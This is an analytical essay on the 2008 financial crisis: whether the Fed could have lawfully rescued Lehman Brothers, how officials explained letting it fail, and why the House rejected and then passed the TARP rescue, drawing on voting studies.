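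Most of Lehman's need for cash came from repos. A repo lender who will not renew returns the securities, and Lehman could have replaced most of the lost cash by pledging them to the Fed. New York Fed staff modelled this in May 2008, in a test based on the collapse of Bear Stearns. Lehman fell $67 billion short of cash in the test, but $88 billion of that outflow was lost repo funding, so the returned securities would have been more than enough to borrow against to cover the shortfall. Outflows that freed no collateral were more dangerous. Ball puts these at $23 billion, and they could have risen to about $44 billion before the listed assets ran out.

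His estimate therefore has some room for error, but not much. He assumes that Lehman's bank subsidiaries would have lost no deposits and that Lehman would have kept lending to its clients. He also values the assets roughly as Lehman did. If the mortgages had been worth only half as much, the same haircut would have reduced the loan to $86 billion, slightly less than Lehman needed.

Ball also works out the worst possible run, in which every creditor who can demand money does so and Lehman cannot sell anything. Lehman owed $572 billion at the end of August, of which $115 billion was unsecured debt not due for at least a year. It could therefore have had to find at most $457 billion. Putting the competing estimates of Lehman's net worth into this calculation gives very different answers:

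| Source of the estimate | Net worth | Value of assets | Most it could have to repay | Collateral left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's accounts | $28 billion | $600 billion | $457 billion | $143 billion |
| Ball, low estimate | −$2 billion | $570 billion | $457 billion | $113 billion |
| Cline and Gagnon, milder figure | −$100 billion | $472 billion | $457 billion | $15 billion |
| Cline and Gagnon, worse figure | −$200 billion | $372 billion | $457 billion | −$85 billion |

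Lehman's collateral would run out if its net worth fell below −$115 billion, which is within Cline and Gagnon's range. With a 16.7% haircut, it would run out at about −$78 billion, even if Lehman first cancelled $273 billion of offsetting trades. The Fed could therefore have safely covered a complete run on Ball's figures, but not on Cline and Gagnon's.

The answer depends much more on what Lehman's assets were worth than on the wording of the statute. Ball's figure has better support than Cline and Gagnon's. He starts from about $60 billion of questionable assets, mainly real estate and private equity, which other financial institutions thought Lehman had overvalued by $15 billion to $30 billion. But prices were still falling. The Fed's loans to dealers lasted one night, and a haircut on an overnight loan only has to cover a day's fall in prices. The Fed could in theory have stopped lending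 on any morning, but stopping would have caused the bankruptcy it was trying to prevent, so it might have had to keep lending for months.

### What the Fed did that weekend

Ball found no sign that anyone at the Fed compared Lehman's collateral with its needs before the bankruptcy. Staff at the Federal Reserve Board and the New York Fed had discussed lending to Lehman since the summer. Patrick Parkinson, a senior economist at the Board, warned Bernanke in July that replacing all of Lehman's repos might not save it. He called a rescue a gamble, though perhaps one worth taking. In a plan that circulated on 10 and 11 September, staff suggested support lasting "two months to a year". Their list of open legal questions did not include whether Lehman's collateral was adequate.

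The officials' accounts are hard to reconcile. Bernanke told the FCIC that the New York Fed had analysed Lehman's finances around the clock and found far too little collateral. Baxter, who worked at the New York Fed, wrote to the commission that officials had never seriously considered such a loan, because it would have been "a bridge to nowhere". The commission's chairman asked Alvarez whether anyone had written a report on the collateral's value, and Alvarez replied that there had been no time. The commission then asked Bernanke in writing for the dollar size of the shortfall. He answered that Lehman had depended on hundreds of billions of dollars of credit, but gave no figure for its collateral.

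The lack of a written analysis is weaker evidence than Ball suggests, because people who decide against a loan over a weekend may not write down why. A bigger problem for the officials is that their explanation changed. On 23 September 2008 Bernanke told the Senate that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" to Lehman, and that investors had had time to prepare for its failure. On 7 October he said for the first time that Lehman had lacked the collateral for a lawful loan, a change the commissioners noted in their final report. Bernanke says that he and Paulson had agreed to be vague, because admitting that the government could not save an investment bank might have started a run on the next one. Paulson says the same and names Morgan Stanley as the firm he was worried about. This is believable, but it means that nobody can rely on what either man said at the time.

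The Fed also limited what Lehman could borrow. Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, testified that his staff heard about the wider list of collateral on Sunday and told him "we're fine", then came back 45 minutes later to say it did not apply to Lehman. Baxter flatly denies this, and Ball finds the evidence mixed. Two other restrictions are better documented:

- The Fed would lend to Lehman's trading firm in New York but not to the one in London. The parent company had guaranteed the London firm's debts, so if London defaulted on Monday the parent would default too.
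- The New York firm could pledge only securities it had already held on Friday 12 September. Other parts of Lehman therefore could not pass their assets to New York to raise cash for the whole group.

Baxter defended the Friday rule by arguing that a bankruptcy court might have taken back anything the parent had transferred. Ball calls this circular because he thinks the rule helped cause the bankruptcy. But a lender who thought Lehman might fail even without the rule had good reason to worry about such transfers.

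### Who made the decision

The decision legally belonged to the Fed, but Ball argues that Paulson made it. On Thursday 11 September, Paulson ruled out public money in a conference call with Bernanke and Geithner, and he repeated this to the heads of the Wall Street firms the next evening. Bernanke spent the weekend in Washington, and Ball finds only a handful of calls between him and New York. According to Sorkin's book, Paulson then insisted that Lehman file at once, partly because he did not want it to use the wider lending facility. Lehman's bankruptcy lawyer says Baxter told the firm on Sunday afternoon to file by midnight, but Baxter testified that the choice always belonged to Lehman's board.

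Ball thinks fear of criticism was one of Paulson's main reasons for opposing a rescue of Lehman. The press and politicians of both parties had attacked the rescue of Bear Stearns and then the takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. On 9 September Paulson's chief of staff wrote to a colleague that he could not "stomach us bailing out lehman" and that it would be "horrible in the press". Sorkin reports that Paulson told the assembled bankers there was "no will to do this in Congress".

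If that quotation is accurate, Congress influenced the decision even though the Fed did not need its vote. Paulson was unwilling to defend another rescue to Congress, and the Fed wanted the Treasury's support before doing anything unpopular. Paulson, however, says that his public refusal was partly a bargaining position, and that he would have let the Fed finance some of Lehman's assets if that had secured a buyer. Bernanke writes that Paulson's statements were "to some extent beside the point", because only the Fed had money to lend.

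Ball also suggests that the officials let Lehman fail because they did not expect so much damage. Bernanke has since said they never doubted that Lehman's failure would be catastrophic. But when the Fed's policy committee met on 16 September, a day after the bankruptcy, three regional Fed presidents praised the decision to let Lehman fail, and Bernanke said the effects on the economy were difficult to assess.

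### AIG, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley

That evening the Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Baxter testified that AIG's sound insurance businesses secured "every penny" of the loan. Unlike Lehman, AIG owned large companies that might keep their value even if its trading arm lost money.

Nobody outside the Fed can check this, because the Fed has never published a value for the collateral. Ball sued for the list of pledged assets and lost. The evidence he found raises doubts. A group of banks had considered lending AIG $75 billion and refused, and a JPMorgan vice chairman later said AIG needed more cash than its assets were worth. New York Fed officials say the banks refused because they were conserving cash after Lehman failed. But on 14 September the New York Fed's staff had warned Geithner that many of AIG's subsidiaries "do not appear to be sources of strength". When AIG's shareholders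 sued over the harsh terms of the loan, Geithner testified that he had seen a substantial risk of losing billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions.

The Fed was more generous still to the last two big investment banks:

| Borrower | Amount | Collateral | Haircut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's New York trading firm, after the bankruptcy | $28 billion | Securities, some of them illiquid | 16.7% on most |
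| AIG | $85 billion, and $38 billion more in October | Mainly shares in its insurance companies | No published value |
| Morgan Stanley | $107 billion at its peak | Bonds and shares, some of very low quality | 6.5% on corporate bonds and shares |
| Goldman Sachs | $69 billion at its peak | Similar | Same |

A week after refusing to lend to Lehman's London firm, the Fed voted to lend to those of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch. This is Ball's best legal argument. The Fed evidently thought section 13(3) allowed loans to a London trading firm against risky securities, and Lehman owned plenty of the same kinds.

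The comparison with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley is weaker evidence that a loan to Lehman would have worked. Goldman raised $5 billion from Warren Buffett's company in late September and Morgan Stanley raised $9 billion from a Japanese bank, whereas Lehman had approached more than thirty possible investors since June without success. Paulson had also asked Congress for $700 billion by the time the two banks were borrowing most heavily. Morgan Stanley's borrowing peaked on 29 September, the day the House rejected the funding, and TARP put capital into both banks the following month. The Fed's loans supported the two banks until Congress funded a rescue, which nobody had asked it to do as of 14 September.

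### Replies to Ball

Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, a response by two economists who are friends of Ball, argues that he puts too much weight on collateral. If a central bank lends to an insolvent firm, short-term creditors are repaid in full and the central bank is repaid before the bondholders, who are left with less. The paper argues that elected politicians should decide who bears such losses. The losses also tend to grow while the firm stays open, and once investors learn that insolvent firms can borrow from the Fed, they will suspect that any firm borrowing from it is insolvent.

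These are good reasons for caution, but they concern what the Fed should do. The two economists say they lack the expertise to judge the strict legal question. They also blame officials for failing to persuade Congress to create a way of closing such firms, which the July hearing showed the officials had hardly tried to do.

Two other scholars disagree about the law itself. Peter Conti-Brown calls the Fed's legal explanation "pure spin" to cover a political decision. Philip Wallach, in *Lehman the Lemon, or Lehman the Forsaken?*, replies that Conti-Brown's reading of section 13(3) leads to absurd results. The economist V. V. Chari (2022), in *Larry Ball's The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, finds Ball's evidence that the Fed could have rescued Lehman compelling. But he thinks the Fed's decision not to do so was reasonable, since each bailout leads investors to expect another.

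Chari's position fits the evidence best. The clause permitted the Fed to lend but did not require it to, and the Fed lent against comparable or worse collateral both before and after that weekend. A loan to Lehman would probably have been lawful, unless Lehman's assets were worth far less than the firms that examined them thought. But the loan would not have given Lehman any capital.

### Would a rescued Lehman have meant no TARP?

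Ball concedes in a footnote that if Lehman had survived, the crisis would have been less severe and "Congress might not have created the TARP". He and Bernanke disagree about almost everything else that happened that weekend, but both think Lehman's failure helped to get the law passed.

The run that spread the crisis beyond Wall Street began at a money market fund that held $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper, and savers pulled about $350 billion out of such funds in a few days. If the Fed had kept Lehman open, the fund would have been repaid, and Congress would have seen another unpopular bailout and little visible damage, much as it had with Bear Stearns.

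Rescuing Lehman would still have left the financial system short of capital. Money and Banking cites a New York University measure that put the US shortfall at more than $900 billion by the end of July 2008, with Lehman outside the ten largest contributors. Stopping the panic would probably have taken less, since it eased after the government supplied far less capital along with its guarantees. But AIG was in trouble whatever happened to Lehman. On 12 September its executives had told the New York Fed that the company would run out of cash in five to ten days.

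The journalist Neil Irwin concludes that if Lehman had been saved, another firm would soon have come close to collapse, with the same demand to let it fail. Equitable Growth's *Assessing Bernanke* (2013) replies that this makes no sense, because if Lehman's failure did no harm, there was no reason to rescue AIG or set up TARP. But Irwin can accept that Lehman's failure did great harm and still think that saving it would only have delayed a similar failure.

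Even delaying Lehman's failure could have helped. Two months of support, the shortest period that Fed staff had suggested, would have carried the firm past the November election. The Treasury could have used the time to write the bank bill it had not drafted in the spring, and members of Congress would no longer have been weeks away from an election. But Paulson would have been asking them for several hundred billion dollars after a third bailout in six months, while Lehman was still open and the worst of the danger was still only predicted.

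## Why did the House reject the rescue on 29 September 2008 and pass it four days later?

The House rejected the rescue by 23 votes, two weeks after Lehman went bankrupt, and passed it by 92 votes four days later. Fifty-eight members switched from no to yes. If they switched because markets fell, the officials' claim looks stronger, because Congress had to see damage before it would act. But they may have switched because of concessions, which the Treasury could have offered in the spring.

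### From the briefing to the agreement

On the evening of Thursday 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke told congressional leaders of both parties that they thought the financial system was close to collapse. By the next morning Christopher Dodd, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was warning that the country could be "days away from a complete meltdown", according to PBS News Hour's *Fed, Congress, President Review Plans to Aid Flailing Financial Markets* (2008). Paulson told reporters that the rescue would cost "hundreds of billions". The Dow was up more than 300 points as he spoke, because investors had begun to expect Congress to act.

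The three-page bill that the Treasury sent on 20 September set almost no conditions. It barred the courts from reviewing the Treasury secretary's decisions and promised Congress a report twice a year. Paulson asked on television that Sunday for a "clean" and "quick" bill. In PBS News Hour's *Congress Mulls $700B Financial Rescue Plan; Morgan, Goldman Shift Operations* (2008), Barney Frank calls him "entirely unreasonable" for expecting Congress to pass it without limits on executives' pay. Richard Shelby, an Alabama Republican, called it "the mother of all bailouts".

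Paulson and Bernanke defended the plan before a Senate committee on 23 September and a House committee the next day. On the night of the first hearing, Marcy Kaptur, an Ohio Democrat, told the House that the plan was a blank check to "white collar criminals of the highest order" (Congressional Record, 2008). So many House Democrats wanted to speak that Frank let members testify as witnesses before Paulson and Bernanke arrived.

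The most useful testimony came from Mel Watt, a North Carolina Democrat, in the House Committee on Financial Services' *The Future of Financial Services* (2009). He said his constituents were asking why Congress should do anything, while Congress was arguing about how. The leaders had heard the reasons on Thursday night, but the public had not. Watt suspected that the administration did not want to admit its share of the blame, but he also accepted that a full explanation "could create a frenzy in the market". Paulson says he had much the same problem with Lehman in the spring.

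Jeb Hensarling, a Texas Republican, told the same hearing that anyone who expected such a decision in 72 hours was "simply naive". He thought it should take days to weeks.

On 25 September President Bush met with John McCain, Barack Obama and the congressional leaders at the White House. Negotiators had announced the outline of a deal that day, but House Republicans did not support it. They wanted the government to insure mortgage securities instead of buying them, with the banks paying premiums. The meeting ended without an agreement. That night regulators closed Washington Mutual, a savings bank with $309 billion of assets, in the largest bank failure in American history.

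The two sides reached a deal late on Saturday 27 September. The bill gave Republicans an insurance programme but kept the asset purchases.

### The price of the power

In its draft, the Treasury requested nearly unlimited discretion. Congress added conditions to that authority before the first vote, but changed its terms very little between the first vote and the second.

| | Treasury draft, 20 September | Bill the House rejected | Law, 3 October |
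|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 pages | About 110 pages | 451 pages |
| Money | $700 billion at once | $700 billion, with half held back | Same |
| Court review | None | Allowed | Same |
| Regular reports to Congress | Every six months | Every 30 days | Same |
| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Those, and other financial instruments if needed | Same |
| Executive pay | No limits | Some limits | Same |
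| Taxpayers' share of any recovery | None required | Warrants in the firms that took part | Same |
| Deposit insurance limit | $100,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 until the end of 2009 |
| Unrelated tax cuts and mental-health rules | None | None | Added by the Senate |

Holding back half the money mattered because members did not trust the Treasury's figure. Steven LaTourette, an Ohio Republican, read the House a remark by a Treasury spokeswoman that the $700 billion was not based on any data: "We just wanted to choose a really large number." Splitting the money in two meant the Treasury would have to come back and explain what it had done with the first $350 billion.

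The law provided extensive but fairly weak oversight. It set up a special inspector general, a congressional panel and an oversight board. Two of the board's five members, the Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Fed, would be reviewing a programme they had designed. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, wanted someone who could block a purchase by refusing to co-sign it. He complained that Congress had instead created a board that "critiques, but cannot stop anything".

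Sherman was equally unimpressed by the limits on pay, which targeted severance packages and would still let a rescued bank pay an executive $1 million a month. The law also required a future president to propose a way of recovering any losses from the financial industry, but Congress would not have to pass the proposal, and Sherman doubted that it would.

A change to the definition of "troubled asset" gave the Treasury more power than it had asked for. The first part of the definition covered mortgages, and securities based on them, issued on or before 14 March 2008, the day of the Bear Stearns loan. The second covered "any other financial instrument" if the Treasury secretary notified Congress in writing. The Treasury later used this second part to buy bank shares.

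Congress was more open than the Treasury about buying equity in banks. Before the final vote, Frank told the House that the bill allowed the government "to buy equity" and that Congress had added the power, according to the Congressional Record's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008). Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker, recalled that Spencer Bachus, the senior Republican on Frank's committee, had argued at the first briefing on 18 September for putting capital into banks. Tom Cole, an Oklahoma Republican, said his ideal plan would include buying preferred shares.

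These statements weaken Swagel's view that an open proposal to put capital into banks would have won no Republican votes in the House, though such a proposal might still have won few. Lynn Westmoreland, a Georgia Republican, agreed that any plan needed "the infusion of capital", but he hoped that tax cuts would bring in private money.

### The defeat

The House voted on Monday 29 September. The October totals below come from ProPublica's *House Vote 681*. Each entry lists votes for the rescue first.

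| House vote | Democrats | Republicans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 140–95 | 65–133 | 205–228 |
| 3 October | 172–63 | 91–108 | 263–171 |

In July, 227 Democrats and only 45 Republicans had voted for HERA. The September bill got 20 more Republican votes than HERA but 87 fewer Democratic votes. One reason is that HERA's rescue powers were part of a housing bill that Democrats already wanted. The September bill called for the Treasury to help homeowners where it could, but it lacked a provision many Democrats wanted, which would have let bankruptcy judges reduce what people owed on their homes. The July vote had suggested that Democrats would rescue financial companies without much Republican support, but too many of them voted against the September bill for it to pass.

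In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), members objected to both the bill's purpose and the way it had reached them. Gresham Barrett, a South Carolina Republican, feared that it would "forever change the face of the American free market". Westmoreland said he knew of only one Financial Services Committee hearing on the plan, with two witnesses, and that the bill had been out for about 24 hours. The leadership had also brought the bill to the floor under a closed rule, which allows no amendments. House Rules Committee Republicans' *Providing for the consideration of the Senate amendment to H.R. 3997* (2008) lists their failed attempts to open the rule, including one to allow a single Republican amendment.

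Even supporters sounded unhappy about the bill. Charles Rangel, the New York Democrat who chaired the tax-writing committee, said he would vote yes because he was "frightened to death" that Paulson might be right.

PBS News Hour (2008) reported that share prices plunged before the result was announced. The S&P 500 index fell 8.8%, its worst day since the crash of October 1987. The Dow lost 777 points, its largest one-day point fall up to then, and American shares lost about $1.2 trillion. In July the Congressional Budget Office had warned of a similar reaction if Congress refused the powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

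### What the Senate added

The Senate voted next, on Wednesday 1 October. Tax measures have to start in the House, so the Senate took a bill on insurance for mental illness that the House had passed in March, replaced its text and put the rescue at the front. It passed the package by 74 votes to 25, with McCain and Obama voting in favour.

The addition most relevant to the crisis was the higher limit on deposit insurance, which covered the savings of small businesses as well as households. Most of the rest had nothing to do with banks. The Senate renewed many expiring tax breaks, including those for research and renewable energy. It also gave relief from the alternative minimum tax, a second income tax calculation meant for the rich that had begun to affect middle-income families, by raising a married couple's exemption from $66,250 to $69,950, according to Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians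 Voted*. Health insurers would have to cover mental illness on the same terms as physical illness. LaTourette listed smaller favours, including $192 million for rum producers and $2 million for makers of children's wooden arrows.

Opponents thought the additions made a bad bill worse. Ginny Brown-Waite, a Florida Republican, said that Americans had hated the bill at $700 billion and "despise it at $850 billion". Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, called it "the same bill plus hundreds of new pages".

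Regulators also announced that they were revising the guidance on mark-to-market accounting, which makes banks record securities at current market prices. Conservatives blamed this rule for making sound banks look insolvent. Barrett said "we've got suspension" of the rule, while Marilyn Musgrave, a Colorado Republican who still voted no, said Congress had only agreed to study it. The law ordered a study and confirmed that regulators could suspend the rule.

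### Why 58 members changed their votes

*Bailout vote switchers & House goodbyes*, a post on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, cites Politico's count of 58 members who switched from no to yes. One Democrat switched from yes to no, and one Republican who had missed the first vote took part in the second. Combined with the party totals, these figures mean that 33 Democrats and 25 Republicans switched to yes.

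Nine of them explained themselves in the debate of 3 October:

| Member | What had changed, by the member's own account |
|---|---|
| Barrett (Republican, South Carolina) | Deposit insurance, tax relief, accounting rules |
| Judy Biggert (Republican, Illinois) | The same, and "the time for seeking better options has run out" |
| Bill Pascrell (Democrat, New Jersey) | Tax breaks, mental-health insurance, deposit insurance |
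| Mazie Hirono (Democrat, Hawaii) | The same, and a conversation with Obama |
| Barbara Lee (Democrat, California) | The state treasurer's warning about cuts to public services |
| Joe Baca (Democrat, California) | The state's cash shortage, vanishing car loans, a promised hearing on his own bill |
| Sheila Jackson-Lee (Democrat, Texas) | Job losses, scarce credit, a visit home, a meeting with a Treasury official |
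| Donna Edwards (Democrat, Maryland) | Frank's assurance that the Treasury could help homeowners directly |
| David Scott (Democrat, Georgia) | Frank's acceptance of two of his four proposals on foreclosures |

The market's fall is the most obvious explanation and the one the leadership gave. Steny Hoyer, the Democratic majority leader, said some members "were convinced" when $1.2 trillion disappeared "in about 120 seconds". But several of the nine talked more about credit than about shares. Lee and Baca were responding to news that California needed to borrow $7 billion and might run out of cash by the end of October, which would delay teachers' pay. The state treasurer said on 1 October that the markets had been closed to state and local governments for ten days, so the trouble had started about a week before the first vote. Some members may therefore have been reacting to damage they had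 only just heard about.

The additions mattered to Pascrell, who admitted that there was "some junk in this bill" but credited the two senior members of the tax committee with winning him over. If many others voted for the same reason, the officials' claim is weaker. Congress had argued about those tax breaks all year and had last raised the deposit insurance limit 28 years earlier, so a bill in April could have included both. Jeff Fortenberry, a Nebraska Republican who had voted no, similarly argues in *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (Fortenberry 2008) that the House won the higher limit and the accounting change because it had refused on Monday.

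The effect of pressure from constituents is hard to separate from that of the market's fall, which had also reduced voters' retirement savings. Hoyer said that over the four days Americans had told Congress to do something, though not necessarily to pass this bill. Dozens of trade associations, including those of home builders, restaurants and community banks, wrote to members on 2 October demanding a yes vote. But Christopher Shays, a Connecticut Republican who supported the bill both times, said most of his constituents still opposed it, and Cole thought the easy course was to vote no "and hope the bill passes".

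Speeches are weak evidence of motive. A member who reverses himself within a week has to explain it to voters, and it is easier to say that the bill improved than to admit to fear. Barrett defended his switch partly by criticizing the Treasury's original draft for having no oversight, although the bill he rejected on Monday had plenty of it. Statistical studies of the votes instead look at members' districts, donors and ideology.

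The damage probably did more to pass the bill than the additions did. Congressional leaders had already made concessions for nine days and still lost. After the market fell, they won over 58 members, when 12 would have been enough. The additions gave many of those members a way to justify switching, and may have determined which of them switched. This fits Swagel's version of the claim better than Bernanke's, because what persuaded members seems to have been trouble reaching their own states and districts rather than the failure of a large firm.

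### Would a better bill have passed the first time?

Those 12 members are the best argument for this view. If they had voted yes on 29 September, the bill would have passed by 217 to 216, and people would now cite the episode as proof that Congress acts promptly once a large bank fails. With a margin this small, almost any improvement in the drafting or the explanation might have changed the result.

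The bill and the case made for it could have been better. The Treasury could have sent a fuller draft, without the ban on court review that opponents could easily attack for a week. Edwards changed her vote after Frank confirmed how the Treasury could use a power in the bill, which suggests that at least one no vote came from a failure to explain that power. Sherman proposed authorizing $200 billion first and more later. Before the second vote, Bachus and LaTourette asked the Rules Committee to limit the first payment to $250 billion, and the committee refused by 8 votes to 4. That amount would have covered the whole share-purchase programme that the Treasury announced 11 days after the vote, though a smaller sum might have done less to calm investors.

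The argument against waiting for a better bill is that the opponents disagreed about what it should contain. Changing the bankruptcy law would have pleased Democrats but driven away Republicans, and cutting capital gains tax would have done the reverse. Cole said that he and his colleagues all had plans they preferred, but that none of those plans could get 218 votes. Even after the market fell, 171 members voted no, including conservatives such as Hensarling who opposed the whole idea. More hearings would also have taken time, and the failure of Washington Mutual showed how fast conditions were getting worse.

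A better-handled bill might well have passed on 29 September, but the defeat is still strong evidence that Congress would have resisted a similar request in the spring. Most of the House voted no even though the catastrophe was already plain to see. Lehman had failed, the Fed had rescued AIG, and savers had run from money market funds. That morning the FDIC had used its systemic risk exception for the first time, to arrange a sale of Wachovia, a very large bank.

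The crisis was less visible to voters than to Congress. On the day the bill passed, Paul Ryan, a Wisconsin Republican who supported it, imagined his constituents mowing their lawns and "seeing a sunny sky" while Congress watched a storm approach. An official asking for the same rescue in April would have faced voters who saw even less sign of trouble, but the election would not have been only five weeks away.

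Officials had feared that asking Congress for a rescue and being refused would hurt the markets. The House's refusal did hurt them badly, but the House reversed it four days later, and the refusal probably helped to produce the law. A refusal in the spring might also have frightened Congress into changing its mind, but Lehman relied on overnight loans and might not have lasted four days.

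## What do voting studies say about which members supported the rescue?

The most detailed statistical analysis of who supported the rescue is Mian, Sufi and Trebbi's *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (2009). They studied the House votes on the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (EESA), which created TARP, and on HERA, which they call the American Housing Rescue and Foreclosure Prevention Act.

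The two laws are useful to compare because people expected HERA to mainly help borrowers who had fallen behind on their mortgages and EESA to help the financial industry. Both went against the conservative belief that government should stay out of markets.

### How the study worked

Mian and colleagues measured three things for each member:

- The mortgage default rate in the district at the end of 2007, from the credit-reporting company Equifax. They counted debt as in default once it was 30 days overdue. The average was 5.5% in Republican districts and 6.8% in Democratic ones, up from 3.3% and 3.9% two years earlier.
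- Campaign contributions from finance, insurance and real estate. These had averaged $163,000 per two-year election cycle for Republicans and $138,000 for Democrats.
- The member's ideology, measured by DW-NOMINATE. This is a score that the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed, which uses a member's past votes to place him or her on a line from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive). The average Democrat scored −0.41 in June 2008, and the average Republican 0.55.

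They then looked for the equation that best predicted each vote from these measures. For HERA they used only the 194 Republicans who voted, because all but three Democrats had voted yes:

chance of a yes vote = 0.015 + 6.66 × default rate − 0.866 × conservatism + 0.028 × log of contributions

Under the equation, a Republican with average conservatism, an average district default rate and the party's median contributions of $105,000 per cycle had a 23% chance of voting yes. That matches the share of Republicans who did, 45 of 194. If 7.4% of the district's mortgage debt had been in default instead of the average 5.5%, the chance would have been 36%. That difference of 1.9 percentage points is one standard deviation, roughly how much Republican districts typically differed from the average.

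### What moved Republicans on the housing bill

Members seem to have responded to the specific problem that the bill addressed. The rise in a district's mortgage default rate since 2005 predicted votes, but its level in 2005 did not. Defaults on car loans and credit cards made no difference either, although they tended to be high in the same districts. Among Republicans, the mortgage default rate had almost no correlation with ideology, so the result does not seem to come from high-default districts electing more moderate Republicans.

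Republicans responded more to local defaults when they had reason to fear losing their seats. In the 18 Republican districts won by less than 4% in 2006, defaults had about twice the usual effect. Republicans also responded more to defaults in neighbourhoods with many registered Republicans. Mian and colleagues had to infer this from postal codes, because their data did not show which individual voters were behind on their loans.

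The study also covers the House vote on the housing bill in May 2008, when Bush was threatening a veto and the bill did not yet contain the Treasury's powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Local defaults made Republicans more likely to vote yes. The estimated effect was smaller than in July, but the difference could be due to chance. So four months before Lehman failed, some Republicans were already willing to defy their own president over defaults in their districts.

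### What predicted votes for the bank rescue

The same measures produce very different results for the 3 October vote. The sample for this vote is the whole House, because both parties were divided.

| Difference between two otherwise similar members | HERA, July (Republicans only) | EESA, 3 October (all members) |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate 1.9 points higher | +13 points | No clear effect |
| Financial industry contributions 2.6 times as large | No clear effect | +6 points |
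| Two percentage points more of the district's workers in finance | Not tested | +6 points |
| Ideology score 0.18 more conservative | −16 points | −6 points |

A difference of 0.18 in ideology score is typical within either party. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican is about five times as large and corresponds to a 30-percentage-point difference in the chance of voting for EESA. Once the equation included ideology, a member's party made no further difference.

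The estimates for contributions are less solid than those for defaults. The first version of *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi 2008) put the effect at 10 points instead of 6. Donors may also give to members who already agree with them. The later version tests this by looking at retiring members, who no longer needed campaign money. Past contributions did not predict their votes, which Mian and colleagues take as a sign that money influenced other members' votes.

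That test is weaker than it sounds. The sample of retiring members is small (the paper gives 24 in one place and 34 in another), and nearly all of them seem to have voted yes on 29 September. If most voted yes again on 3 October, there was little variation for contributions, or anything else, to explain.

The basic equation for the October vote, which includes defaults, ideology and contributions, accounts for only 11% of the variation among members, so it leaves out most of what decided individual votes.

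### Why strong conservatives were hard to move

Mian and colleagues also found that local defaults had less effect on the HERA votes of more conservative Republicans. The effect of the default rate was 21.7 − 29.0 × the member's ideology score. If defaults rose by one standard deviation, a Republican of average conservatism became 11 points more likely to vote yes, and a fairly moderate one 21 points more likely. A Republican one standard deviation more conservative than average hardly responded.

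Contributions similarly had a large effect on liberal members and almost none on conservative ones in the EESA vote. This result is less robust, because it loses statistical significance when the equation controls for many other differences between districts.

The economists describe ideology as a partial commitment against bailouts. If banks know that many members will vote no even in a severe crisis, they have less reason to take excessive risks in the expectation of a rescue. That firmness becomes a serious problem once a rescue is needed. Worse news can win over members who are nearly undecided, but few committed opponents. An official who waits for damage to change minds therefore needs enough persuadable members to reach a majority. The study cannot establish whether the firmest conservatives were following their own beliefs or those of their voters.

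*Political fortunes*, an essay by the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, argues more broadly that ideology and a political system that favours the status quo limited and delayed the government's response after the housing bubble burst. Congress settled the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when many mortgage lenders failed, with less conflict than in 2008. The essay attributes this to less polarized parties and a smaller economic shock. If a smaller shock made agreement easier, Congress does not always need a larger disaster to act, though in the 1980s it acted after many lenders had already failed.

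### Elections and retirement

The threat of losing an election predicted votes on 29 September very well. The statistician Nate Silver compared the vote with a list of members in close races, and Outside the Beltway's *Vulnerable Congressmen Doomed Bailout* gives the results:

| Members | Yes | No | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans in close races | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| Other Republicans | 62 | 116 | 35% |
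| Democrats in close races | 5 | 13 | 28% |
| Other Democrats | 135 | 82 | 62% |

If the 38 members in close races had voted yes at the same rates as their safer colleagues, the bill would have gained about 10 of the 12 votes it needed. Fear of the voters therefore explains much of the defeat, though perhaps not quite all. Silver's list was also narrow. Salon's *Bailout was kryptonite for vulnerable House members* (2008) reports that the Cook Political Report, which rates elections, counted 54 competitive races.

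Binder and Spindel (2008), in *The Financial Bailout Bill Heads Back to the House*, found the same pattern and noted that nearly all of the roughly two dozen retiring members had supported the bill. But they pointed out that barely a third of Republicans in safe seats voted yes, although these members had less to fear from the election.

### Where the studies disagree

Binder and Spindel call the first vote "ends-against-the-middle" because the most liberal Democrats and the most conservative Republicans both opposed the bill. The liberals thought it did too little for homeowners. The main equation that Mian and colleagues used cannot show this pattern, because it relates support to ideology with a single straight line that makes the most liberal members the most likely supporters.

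Ramírez, in *The $700 Billion Bailout*, a study for the FDIC's research centre, doubts that ideology mattered much on 29 September. His analysis includes a commercial rating, from roughly 0 to 100, of how effectively each member could advance an agenda. He found that donations from companies' and trade groups' political action committees made a yes vote more likely only for members who scored above about 14, roughly the more powerful half. Local unemployment also made a yes vote more likely, but mainly among less powerful members. His disagreement over ideology is partly technical. Party and ideology overlap so much that neither appears significant when his equation includes both, but if he drops one, the other becomes significant.

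Tahoun and van Lent (2016), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and the Stabilization of Financial Markets*, compared members' votes with their personal investments. In 2008, 126 House members held investments in financial companies. The predicted chance of a yes vote on 29 September was 67% for these members and 41% for the rest, and on 3 October it was 73% and 54%. Members who had sold their financial shares before 2008 were no more likely to vote yes than members who had never owned any, which suggests that current holdings mattered, and not just a belief among investors that banks are important. Tahoun and van Lent still advise caution, because they could not assign investments to members at random.

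| | Mian and colleagues | Ramírez | Tahoun and van Lent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations, 29 September | More yes votes | More yes votes, but only among powerful members | Little effect |
| Donations, 3 October | More yes votes | More yes votes among about 72% of members | More yes votes |
| Ideology, 29 September | Conservatives less likely to vote yes | No clear effect | Republicans less likely to vote yes |
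| Local economic trouble | No clear effect on either vote | More yes votes among weaker members | Some sign of more yes votes |

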